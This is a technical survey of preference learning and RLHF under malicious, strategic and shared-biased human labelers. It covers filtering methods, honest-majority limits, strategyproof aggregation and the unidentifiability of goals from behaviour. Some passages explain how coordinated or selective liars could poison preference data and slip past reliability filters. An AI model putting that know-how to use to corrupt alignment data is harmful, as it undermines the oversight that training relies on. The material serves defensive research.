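Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious labelers before it runs Rank Centrality. For each option, say summary A, it goes through these steps:

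1. Choose *k* labelers at random and have each of them compare A with all of its *d* opponents.
2. Give every opponent a plus or a minus sign, and add up each labeler's answers with those signs.
3. Find the median of the *k* totals and mark the labelers whose totals are far from it.
4. Repeat this for all $2^d$ patterns of signs. Whenever a pattern marks more labelers than chance would explain, remove those labelers' answers about A.

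The signs help detect attacks that a simple count of wins would miss. Suppose the attackers choose A over B and C, but choose D and E over A. Their total number of votes for A looks normal. If we give the comparisons with B and C a plus sign and those with D and E a minus sign, the attackers' totals stand out.

If most of the *k* labelers are honest, the median stays close to the honest average. Attackers who keep their totals near the median under every pattern can't move the scores much, and those who stray from it risk removal. A few may stray and survive, but too few to change the scores much. The method doesn't try to catch every malicious labeler, which Datar and colleagues consider an advantage because a labeler whose lies do little damage may also give useful answers.

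Checking every pattern is slow. The running time grows at least as fast as $n^6$ in the number of options *n*, which is 64 trillion steps for 200 options. A faster version splits each option's opponents into groups of at most log₂ *n*, so that each group has at most *n* patterns, and the running time grows with $n^2$. If *b* is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest and *L* is the logarithm of *n*, the fast version's error is, with high probability, at most

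$$480\,b^{5/2}\cdot\max\big(L/k,\ \sqrt{(\log L)/L}\,\big).$$

The theorem also requires a minimum number of labelers per pair. For 200 options, that minimum is about 560 when 20% of the pool is malicious and about 5,100 when 40% is.

The bound shrinks to zero as the number of options grows, but extremely slowly. A learner that gave every option the same score would have an error below 1, yet even in the most favourable case, where *b* is 1, the bound falls below 1 only when *n* has about 1.5 million digits. The theorem shows that a learner can in principle cope with any share of malicious labelers below one half, but it gives no useful error estimate for a list of summaries.

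In simulations, the method performs much better than its theorem guarantees. Datar and colleagues tested four attacks on 200 options, with 100 labelers per pair. These are the results with 30% malicious labelers, the highest share they tested. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct ranking and around 0 for a random one.

| What malicious labelers do | Error, Rank Centrality | Error, with filter | Rank agreement, Rank Centrality | Rank agreement, with filter |
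|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the same random ranking | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Always pick the worse option | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Decide as an honest labeler would, then flip the answer | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick the worse option on about half the pairs, answer honestly on the rest | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The most blatant liars do the most harm to plain Rank Centrality but are the easiest to filter out. Malicious labelers evade the filter better if they agree on an arbitrary ranking, because their answers are then often right by chance.

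The theorem doesn't cover the filter in these tests, because Datar and colleagues used a lower threshold than the one in the proof. With the proof's threshold, the filter couldn't mark anybody unless there were more than 10²¹ options. None of the four attacks was designed to get around the filter, although the adversary in the model knows enough to try.

They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people and simulated the malicious voters. When 20% of voters reversed the true ranking, the filter cut the error from 0.37 to 0.17. When 20% followed one random ranking, the filter raised the error slightly, from 0.24 to 0.27. The comparison favours plain Rank Centrality, because the "true" scores were computed by running Rank Centrality on the honest votes. The filter also has little data on each labeler, because ten options give only nine answers per option.

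### Why malicious labelers must be a minority

A ranking method that has only the votes to go on needs an honest majority. Suppose 50 labelers vote as if the first half of the options were the good ones, and 50 vote as if the second half were. Either group could be the honest one, and the method receives the same votes in both cases, so its output can't depend on which group is honest. The two possible sets of true scores are too far apart for any output to be close to both, so no method can come close to the true scores more than half the time in each case. If malicious labelers outnumber honest ones, the surplus can cast meaningless votes and leave the same tie.

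The limit on malicious voters is lower when nobody collects the votes centrally. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) studies voters who have to agree on a ranking by sending each other messages. Its methods require that fewer than a third of the voters be malicious, the usual condition for this kind of agreement, because a malicious voter can tell different people different things. A company that gathers all the answers itself doesn't have this problem.

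A 2020 method by Agarwal and others, which Datar and colleagues compare with their own, assumes that an adversary corrupts whole pairs and leaves the rest clean. If a single malicious vote counts as corrupting a pair, this model fits a mixed crowd poorly, because with 15 labelers per pair and 20% of the pool malicious, about 96% of pairs have at least one malicious vote. The model is better suited to an attacker who edits the stored results for a few pairs, or to a question that nearly all labelers get wrong. In those cases, a filter that compares labelers with each other can't help, because it can't distinguish the honest ones from the rest.

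### What a few trusted judgments buy

In the 50–50 example, one trusted answer on a pair that divides the groups would show which group to believe. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends this idea to any honest share α, even far below one half. False data either look like the honest data, in which case they can't distort the result much, or look very different and form their own cluster. The learner can therefore often produce a short list of answers, roughly one for each cluster of size α, one of which is guaranteed to be nearly right. Choosing among *M* answers then takes on the order of log *M* trusted data points.

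*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods guarantee only a rough answer on the list, so the learner can pick the best entry and still be far from the correct answer.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) answer this question for ratings in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. A manager wants to find the best fraction β of a large collection, such as the top fifth of a set of summaries. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

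1. Each rater scores a small random selection of items.
2. The computer predicts which items each rater would put in the top share β. Any two raters have few items in common, so it fills the gaps by looking for patterns that many raters share. Reliable raters have nearly the same favourites and form one large group.
3. The manager rates some random items, after everyone else has finished, so that the attackers can't prepare for them.
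4. The computer keeps the raters whose predicted favourites fit the manager's ratings best, and combines their lists.

Every rater's list is the same length. Without that rule, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to only a tenth.

The selected items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, if each rater scores on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$ items and the manager on the order of $\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)/(\beta\epsilon^2)$, where α is the fraction of reliable raters and β is the fraction of items to select. With α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, that is about 49,000 items per rater and 520 for the manager, ignoring constant factors. Surprisingly, neither number grows with the size of the collection, but unless the collection is enormous, every rater would have to rate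 everything. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the number of items per rater is much higher than necessary and mention a formula that would reduce it to about 115, but they don't prove it.

Reliable raters can differ in how harsh they are, as long as they put the items in roughly the manager's order. Their errors must be independent, so the result doesn't cover mistakes they share.

Meister and Valiant (2017) show in *A Data Prism* that honest raters can be a minority if the learner also has a fixed number of trusted judgments. Suppose each rater judges two random items as good or bad, so each pair has four possible answers. If more than a quarter of the raters are honest and correct, the true answer makes up more than a quarter of the answers, whatever the other raters do. At least one of the other three answers must then fall below a quarter, and the learner can rule it out. Doing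 this for every pair leaves a limited number of clearly different ways to label the whole collection, and the learner uses the trusted judgments to pick one that is nearly right.

If each rater judges *r* items and honest raters make no errors, the share of honest raters only has to exceed $1/2^r$, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten items. If honest raters err 10% of the time, the share has to exceed 1 in 357. Below this limit, the other raters can make every pattern of answers equally common, so the data contain no information. The method also needs more than $n^r$ raters for *n* items. For 100 items, that is over 10,000 raters if each judges two, and over 10²⁰ if each judges ten.

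Awasthi and colleagues need far fewer trusted answers, because they assume that a share of the labelers answers every question correctly. The learner finds a question that splits the labelers almost evenly, asks an expert for the true answer, and then uses only the labelers who got it right. If 40% of labelers are honest and 52% pass, 77% of those who remain are honest, which is enough for a majority vote. One expert answer is enough in this case, and at most 2/α are needed when a share α of labelers is honest. The test works only if later labelers can't tell the test question from an ordinary one, since otherwise a malicious labeler could answer it correctly and lie afterwards.

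### Malicious labelers in chatbot training

Methods for chatbot data usually estimate each labeler's reliability from agreement with the others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this for DPO. It estimates the true answers from the votes, uses them to estimate how often each labeler gives each kind of wrong answer, then uses those error rates to improve the estimated answers, repeating until the estimates stop changing. It then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable labelers disagree, but never less than half the maximum weight.

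A method that estimates each labeler's reliability can deal with a labeler who nearly always lies, because it can count that person's vote for A as evidence for B. A selective liar is harder to handle. Someone who answers 95% of comparisons correctly and lies only about invented figures looks 95% reliable. In a two-answer version of the model, that person's vote outweighs the combined votes of two honest labelers who are each right 80% of the time. The method also assumes that each comparison has one true answer. If malicious labelers form a coordinated majority, it may settle on their answer and rate the honest labelers as unreliable.

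Tests seldom include attackers like these. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares several such methods with up to half of the annotators "adversarial". These annotators flip every label when there are two classes and choose at random when there are more, so none of them lies selectively. The classic Dawid-Skene method did better than the newer models when few annotators were adversarial and generally worse when many were.

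Removing labelers who look unreliable can also change whose opinions count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts.

Researchers in this field have also begun to use trusted judgments. Noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to estimate how noisy it is, so *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of carefully checked ratings. It uses them to estimate, for each reply, the chance of a bad rating if the reply is good and the chance of a good rating if it is bad, and then corrects the training for both. The two chances must add up to less than 1. If they are equal, each must be below one half, which is the same honest-majority condition as before, applied to every reply. An attacker who controls most of the ratings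 on one narrow topic would violate this condition on that topic, even with very few false ratings overall.

In October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* still described defences against deliberate attacks on fixed preference datasets as a research gap, because existing methods for such datasets mostly address random noise. Its own defence, Trim-K, assumes a limit on the number of false labels, not malicious labelers. If everyone labels the same number of comparisons and 5% of labelers are malicious, that limit must be at least 5% of the dataset to be safe. A learner that knows who gave each label could do better, because it could check a suspicious labeler's other answers.

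## What changes when labelers misreport to get their own way?

Strategic labelers lie only to get a system that suits their own taste, so the learner can predict how they will respond to a given rule for combining answers, and can look for a rule that gives them no reason to lie. With malicious labelers, the learner has to prepare for every possible answer. A lie budget doesn't fit strategic labelers, because the same people might misreport all their answers under one rule and none under another.

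Suppose five labelers want summaries of 100, 120, 150, 200 and 280 words, and the learner sets the length to the mean of the ideal lengths they report. Honest answers give 170 words. The labeler who wants 200 can say 350 instead, which raises the mean to exactly 200. The others can exaggerate too. If answers must lie between 0 and 500, the three who want the shortest summaries will say 0 and the other two will say 500. All five answers are then false, the mean is 200, and nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.

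If the learner uses the median, honest answers produce a 150-word summary. The labeler who wants 200 gains nothing by saying 350, because the middle answer is still 150, and saying less than 150 would make the summary shorter. The same reasoning applies to the other four labelers. It assumes only that each labeler likes a summary less the further its length is from their ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit the general result to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin.

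Using the median removes the reason to lie for a labeler who cares about the length, but it doesn't stop a malicious one. If the person who wants 200 words decided to do damage instead, they could say 0 and pull the median down to 120.

### How one labeler can ruin the result

Labelers who compare summaries express their ideal only indirectly. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each of *m* labelers answers *T* fixed comparisons, and a strategic labeler answers as if they weighted the *d* features differently. The learner maximises the average reward across labelers, on the assumption that the labelers represent the people the system will serve.

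A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. If $w_i$ are labeler *i*'s true weights, $\tilde w$ any false ones and $D_{-i}$ the other labelers' answers, this means

$$\mathbb E\big[J_i(w_i, D_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[J_i(\tilde w, D_{-i})\big],$$

where $J_i$ is the reward that labeler *i* truly gets from the resulting policy. The average is over the random errors in labeler *i*'s answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare ways of answering, not single answers, because otherwise a labeler who noticed and corrected a slip would count as manipulating the system. If misreporting can gain a labeler at most ε, the method is ε-strategyproof.

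Under existing methods, a labeler can gain by misreporting even in tiny examples. Suppose summary A scores 0.5 on both accuracy and brevity, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. Labeler 1 cares only about accuracy and labeler 2 only about brevity, each with a weight of 1. A gives a total reward of 1 and B gives 0.75, so a learner that maximises the total picks A. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike brevity by reporting a weight of −1 on it, the two labelers' brevity weights cancel and B wins. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size wouldn't prevent this, because B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible.

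The damage can be much larger when a labeler overstates a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose four labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.25, and a fifth cares only about British spelling, with a weight of 1. Summary A is almost perfectly accurate. Summary B is inaccurate, has a trace of British spelling worth 0.01, and is full of emojis. The fifth labeler claims to care only about emojis, with a weight of 1. No other labeler's answers offset this claim, so emojis get the full weight, and with suitable scores B narrowly wins. The fifth labeler gains 0.01, while the labelers' total reward drops from about 1 to 0.01.

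This example depends on the honest labelers having mild preferences. Their four weights add up to no more than the weight the fifth labeler may claim alone.

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's answers instead of estimating each labeler's weights, but this also rewards misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and others showing that pooling acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters place it above the others. Suppose three labelers rank three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons, A six and C two. If two of the first three labelers falsely say that C is better than B, B drops to five wins and their favourite, A, comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that the design of data collection has to account for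 incentives, since labelers can act strategically once they understand the rule.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite argument

No method of combining the answers can solve this in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to elections in which voters rank the candidates and at least three candidates can win. If no voter can ever get a better result by submitting a false ranking, then one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

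Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such election into a preference-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a summary with its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking. A labeler's favourite has a reward of 1, their second choice slightly less, and the rest almost 0. A strategyproof learning method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow the same labeler or always choose from the same one or two summaries, whatever the labelers report.

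Suppose there are ten labelers and the method always picks labeler 1's favorite summary. Labeler 1 likes summary A best and B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method picks A, which gives a total reward of about 1, when B would have given nearly 10. A method that can choose only two summaries does badly whenever everyone finds both of them worthless. With *m* labelers, a strategyproof method can therefore guarantee at most 1/*m* of the best possible total, and collecting more answers doesn't raise that limit.

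Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't avoid the limit. If ten labelers have ten different favourites but the same close second choice, the lottery always picks a summary that suits one of them and never the one that would suit all ten. The paper uses a later theorem by Gibbard to extend its proof to methods that choose at random.

The theorem assumes that voters can rank the options in any order. Its limit did not apply to the median in the example of the five lengths because nobody there could like both 100 and 280 words but hate 150.

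### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes a median for each feature. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.

1. The learner computes an MLE for each labeler separately, from that person's *T* answers.
2. Around each estimate, it draws a confidence region of weights that the answers leave plausible. The region shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/T}$, apart from logarithmic factors.
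3. It picks one set of weights from each region and takes the median feature by feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of plausible medians.
4. It chooses the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.

The guarantees assume that the average feature scores of the available policies fill a box, or hyperrectangle. For summaries, this means the learner can set accuracy anywhere in its range without affecting how brief the summaries can be. The best policy pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative, so the labelers are in effect voting for more or less of each feature.

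If the median reported weight on brevity is positive, a labeler who wants brevity already gets as much of it as possible. If the median is negative, it stays negative even if the labeler exaggerates that preference. Honesty would therefore always be a best strategy if the learner knew the reported weights exactly.

Real features are rarely this independent, since a very brief summary can't contain every detail. When the learner has to trade features against each other, the sizes of the weights matter, and labelers can again gain by exaggerating. The table shows this for summaries A and B from the earlier example, with three labelers.

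| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Labeler 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Median, honest reports | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Median if labeler 1 reports 10 for accuracy | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

When all labelers report honestly, the learner picks A, which also has the highest total reward. Labeler 1 slightly prefers B and gets the learner to pick it by reporting twice their true weight on accuracy.

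### How many labelers and answers the bounds require

Even with the box assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the learner has to estimate the weights from noisy answers. A labeler who mildly likes brevity might, by bad luck, give answers that suggest the opposite, and exaggerating protects against this. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

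$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac dT}, \qquad \text{loss of average reward} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac dm}+\kappa^* m\sqrt{\frac dT}.$$

κ and κ* are larger when the questions cover the relevant features poorly. For the loss, the questions only have to cover what the best policy does. For the gain from lying, each labeler's questions have to cover every policy, because a lie could steer the learner towards any of them. The labeler can't change either number, since both depend on the questions, not the answers.

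With ten features and κ = κ* = 1, the formulas give:

| Labelers, *m* | Answers from each, *T* | Gain from lying | Loss of average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

With a thousand answers per person, labelers gain fairly little by lying, but the bound on the loss requires far more answers than anyone could give. The bound also gets worse when the learner recruits more labelers without asking each of them more questions. The factor *m* in the second term is probably too pessimistic, because if every labeler's estimated weight on brevity is off by at most 0.1, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many labelers there are.

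The first term may be too optimistic. It relies on the median getting close to the mean as the number of labelers grows, which happens if their weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose nine in ten labelers slightly prefer short summaries, with a weight of 1 on brevity, and the tenth needs long ones for work, with a weight of −10. The average weight is −0.1, so long summaries are better on average, but the median is 1, so the learner writes short ones. Adding labelers from the same population doesn't change this.

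Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the same bound on the loss holds if labelers exaggerate in whatever way is always safe for them. These labelers overstate the strength of a preference but never reverse its direction, which helps the learner get the direction right. The paper's results are all theoretical, so it remains unknown how the method would work with real labelers.

### Voting on each question

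In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study pooled RLHF for a model that chooses between two options at a time. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. If the same labelers are equally likely to answer every question, the trained model gives each person the same expected reward as a system that picks a labeler at random for every question and copies their answer.

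When the system follows a randomly chosen labeler, a labeler always gains by exaggerating. Suppose option A is better for a labeler by 1 unit of utility, so an honest Bradley–Terry labeler picks it 73% of the time. If that person is one of ten labelers and eliminates their random errors by always picking A, the system chooses A 2.7 percentage points more often.

If all labelers always choose the option they prefer, pooled RLHF is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by answering differently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because a labeler's reward is a sum over separate two-option questions, which can't produce every possible ranking of the models. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that other ways of voting on each question, such as majority rule, are also strategyproof in this setting.

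The drawback is that votes don't show how much a question matters to each labeler. With the nine labelers who slightly prefer short summaries and the one who needs long ones, copying a random labeler gives short summaries 90% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. The paper proves that the loss from copying a random labeler has no upper limit in the worst case.

The loss was limited on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and accidents involving self-driving cars. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. The chatbot data had more disagreement, and some of the 2,387 annotators would have been better off with a model that chose at random. These tests measure the loss from the rule when people answer honestly, since none of the annotators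 had a reason to manipulate it.

### Paying for honest answers

Money can make up for what a labeler loses by being honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several schemes for this, including one based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the example with two labelers, labeler 1's lie raises their own reward by 0.25 but lowers labeler 2's by 0.5. If labeler 1 has to pay that 0.5, the lie is no longer worthwhile.

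The learner can then choose the summary with the highest total reward and still get honest reports, which the 1/*m* limit makes impossible without payments. But the scheme assumes that everyone values the outcome in money and can afford to pay. These assumptions may fit companies that share a model better than they fit people hired to label data. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

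Other schemes pay labelers for their answers when nobody can check the truth. Output agreement pays two people when they give the same answer. The Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict what others will say, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. Both are meant for labelers who want money and don't care what the model learns, so someone with a strong interest in the outcome may prefer to lie and forgo the bonus.

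Some paid labelers also answer carelessly to save effort, so *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models effort as well as honesty. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts and test questions with known answers aren't feasible with anonymous users.

### Giving accurate labelers more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, pay labelers in influence instead of money. For each pair of replies, a labeler reports a probability *q* that the first is better. The system combines the reports in a weighted average, trains the model, and later observes the true answer *p*, which is 1 or 0. It then multiplies each labeler's weight by

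$$1-\alpha\,(q-p)^2,$$

averaged over the questions in that round, where α is a small step size. Everyone's weight shrinks, but accurate labelers lose less.

Because the error is squared, labelers do best by reporting what they believe. A labeler who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say so, 0.28 if they say 0.8 and 0.40 if they say 1. Many other rules that reward accuracy don't have this property. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that sets the weight to 1 for an error of at most 0.2, to 0.5 for an error of at most 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. The same labeler then expects a weight of 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.6 for saying 0.8. Estimating reliability from agreement with the other labelers also fails, because people can gain weight by siding with the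 majority.

With *m* labelers and *R* rounds, the method's average squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most $3\sqrt{\ln m/(2R)}$. For 100 labelers, this bound is 0.46 after 100 rounds, which guarantees very little, since always answering 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. The bound falls to 0.05 after about 8,300 rounds, or roughly 160 years at the weekly pace Hao and Duan suggest, though the method may learn much faster than the bound guarantees. Their 2024 simulation used randomly generated labelers and true answers.

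The method assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible. This differs slightly from wanting influence, which depends on a labeler's share of the total weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that labelers care about the final policy. These assumptions affect whether labelers report truthfully. In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan assume that labelers want the system to select their own report. Taking the median then doesn't lead to truthful reports, because everyone tries to give the middle answer instead of their own.

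The method also needs a true answer that someone can check later. In 2024, Hao and Duan used customers' experience with the deployed model as that answer. Their 2026 paper uses factual questions that pavement sensors can settle afterwards, such as whether a road was congested. They note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. Sensors also can't determine which of two summaries a particular person should prefer.

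### Is a strategic answer an error?

If a wrong answer is one that favours the option with the lower reward, then which answers are wrong depends on whose reward function the learner uses. By the labeler's own rewards, someone who prefers B to C but says the opposite to help A has given a wrong answer. Someone who exaggerates by always picking the option they prefer makes fewer errors than an honest person, but still misleads the learner about how strong the preference is.

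An honest answer can still be wrong when judged by the average of all labelers' rewards. For example, a labeler who needs long summaries may disagree with nine others every time and still be telling the truth. A lie budget that counted disagreements with the majority would count this labeler's honest answers as lies.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers may have. They may extend the designers' preferences to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. In the first role, a labeler who pushes their own taste answers wrongly, even if that taste is sincere. In the second, an answer is wrong if it misstates what the labeler believes or if the belief is mistaken, and it makes sense to give accurate labelers more weight. In the third, an honest answer can't be wrong merely because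 customers later disagree with it, and reweighting labelers by customers' reactions would take influence away from people entitled to it.

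## What if every labeler makes the same mistake?

Honest labelers can all be wrong in the same way. If they all mistake length for thoroughness, repeating a question or asking several labelers produces the same error, so the learner has no correct answers to check the wrong ones against.

### Two goals that produce the same answers

Suppose the labelers care only about accuracy, and summary A is more accurate than summary B, which adds 1 to its reward. But B is 300 words longer, and every labeler responds as if each extra 100 words added 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick A with probability σ(1 − 1.5), or about 38% of the time, so about 62% of their answers are wrong. Unbiased labelers who really do value length at 0.5 per 100 words would also pick A 38% of the time, but for them B is the better summary.

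The two groups answer alike on every other pair too. If $r_i$ is the true reward of option *i* and $b_i$ is the amount by which everyone overrates it, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big((r_i+b_i)-(r_j+b_j)\big).$$

When every labeler has the same bias, their answers depend only on the sum of reward and bias. With more questions or more labelers, the learner can measure this sum very precisely, but it can't tell how much of it is bias. Correcting *k* lies requires the answers for any two candidate rewards to differ in at least 2*k* + 1 places, but here two different rewards can produce identical answers if the difference between their biases offsets the difference between the rewards.

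Comparing only summaries of equal length would avoid the bias, but it wouldn't show whether people value length. Differences in the strength of the bias between labelers don't help much either. If one labeler acts as if 100 words were worth 0.2 and another as if they were worth 0.8, the learner can estimate the difference of 0.6 but can't determine whether either labeler is unbiased.

A cautious learner could still minimise its largest possible regret. Choosing B loses 1 if only accuracy matters, and choosing A loses 0.5 if length matters too, so A is the safer choice. This works because the example allows only two explanations of the answers.

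### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow every possible explanation of a person's behaviour. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They also assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further questions can't add anything.

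Any reward function then fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and others that, whatever the learner does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. For example, if two summaries have rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A learner with no information about the rewards can do no better than toss a coin, which has an expected regret of 1 if one summary is worth 1 and the other −1.

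Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
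- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which every explanation has to contain anyway. A realistic explanation would also have to include many details of the person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make realistic explanations longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

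Simplicity provably can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite, if simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. Labelers who like accurate summaries and usually pick the better one give the same answers as labelers who like inaccurate summaries and usually pick the worse one. The second description needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the first.

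### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes others make. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model includes the normative assumption that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the reversed reward function, but it also makes the learner treat every shared bias as part of the goal.

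*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) adds an assumption about what a person can do. Suppose someone uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee, and can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes they could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill. A robot using the proposed method compares what they did with similar or simpler movements, most of which would have spilled more, and concludes that they wanted the cup upright.

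Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that overestimates people's abilities can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing in the worst case. For labelers, the corresponding ability is noticing the mistake. If nobody had time to check the figures in a summary, their approval of an invented figure is weak evidence of whether they value accuracy.

Labelers may also be mistaken about the system they are training. In an example from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a labeler compares a quick route near a cliff with a slower one. The quick route is the better choice only if the trained system will drive it safely. A preference for the quick route can therefore come from someone who doesn't care about safety or from someone who trusts the system too much.

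Evidence other than behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she decides to call. She may want the money and infer from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident manner that he has the tens. If we could look at the procedure Alice follows, we could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. We would still have to know what the parts of that procedure stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

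### How accurate does the model of the labeler have to be?

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that watches people act and picks the reward function that makes their actions most probable under its model of them. The paper assumes that a learner with the correct model would find a single best reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

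They first consider actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to push a joystick. They show that for any assumed model of how people choose actions and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, yet the squared error of the inferred reward function is more than half of the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner uses it to infer a parameter θ of their reward function. People with θ below 0.001 pick numbers in one tiny window a billion times more often than the learner's model predicts. If the window is narrow enough, they still rarely pick a number in it, so their overall behaviour almost exactly matches the model's predictions. But if the one recorded number is in the window, it is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner doesn't recognise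 it as such.

Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, because their oddities would have to match the recorded data exactly. When there are only two possible answers, as in a comparison, the oddities also can't be confined to a narrow range of answers. A small error in the model can still matter in comparisons if the questions reveal very little about some feature.

Their second result rules out these sudden jumps. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount *c*, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues then prove that

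$$\text{average squared error of the reward parameters} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times\text{average divergence},$$

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the learner's model of it.

Suppose labelers don't value length, but respond as if a longer summary were better by 0.4. When two summaries are otherwise equal, they pick the longer one 60% of the time instead of the 50% that the model predicts. The divergence between their choices and the model's predictions is about 0.02. A learner that ignores the bias infers a weight of 0.4 on length instead of 0, so its squared error is 0.16, within the bound of about 0.18. If the learner corrected for half of the bias, its squared error would fall to 0.04. The theorem shows that better models of human error lead to better estimates of the reward function, but the learner can't use it to measure how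 wrong its current model is.

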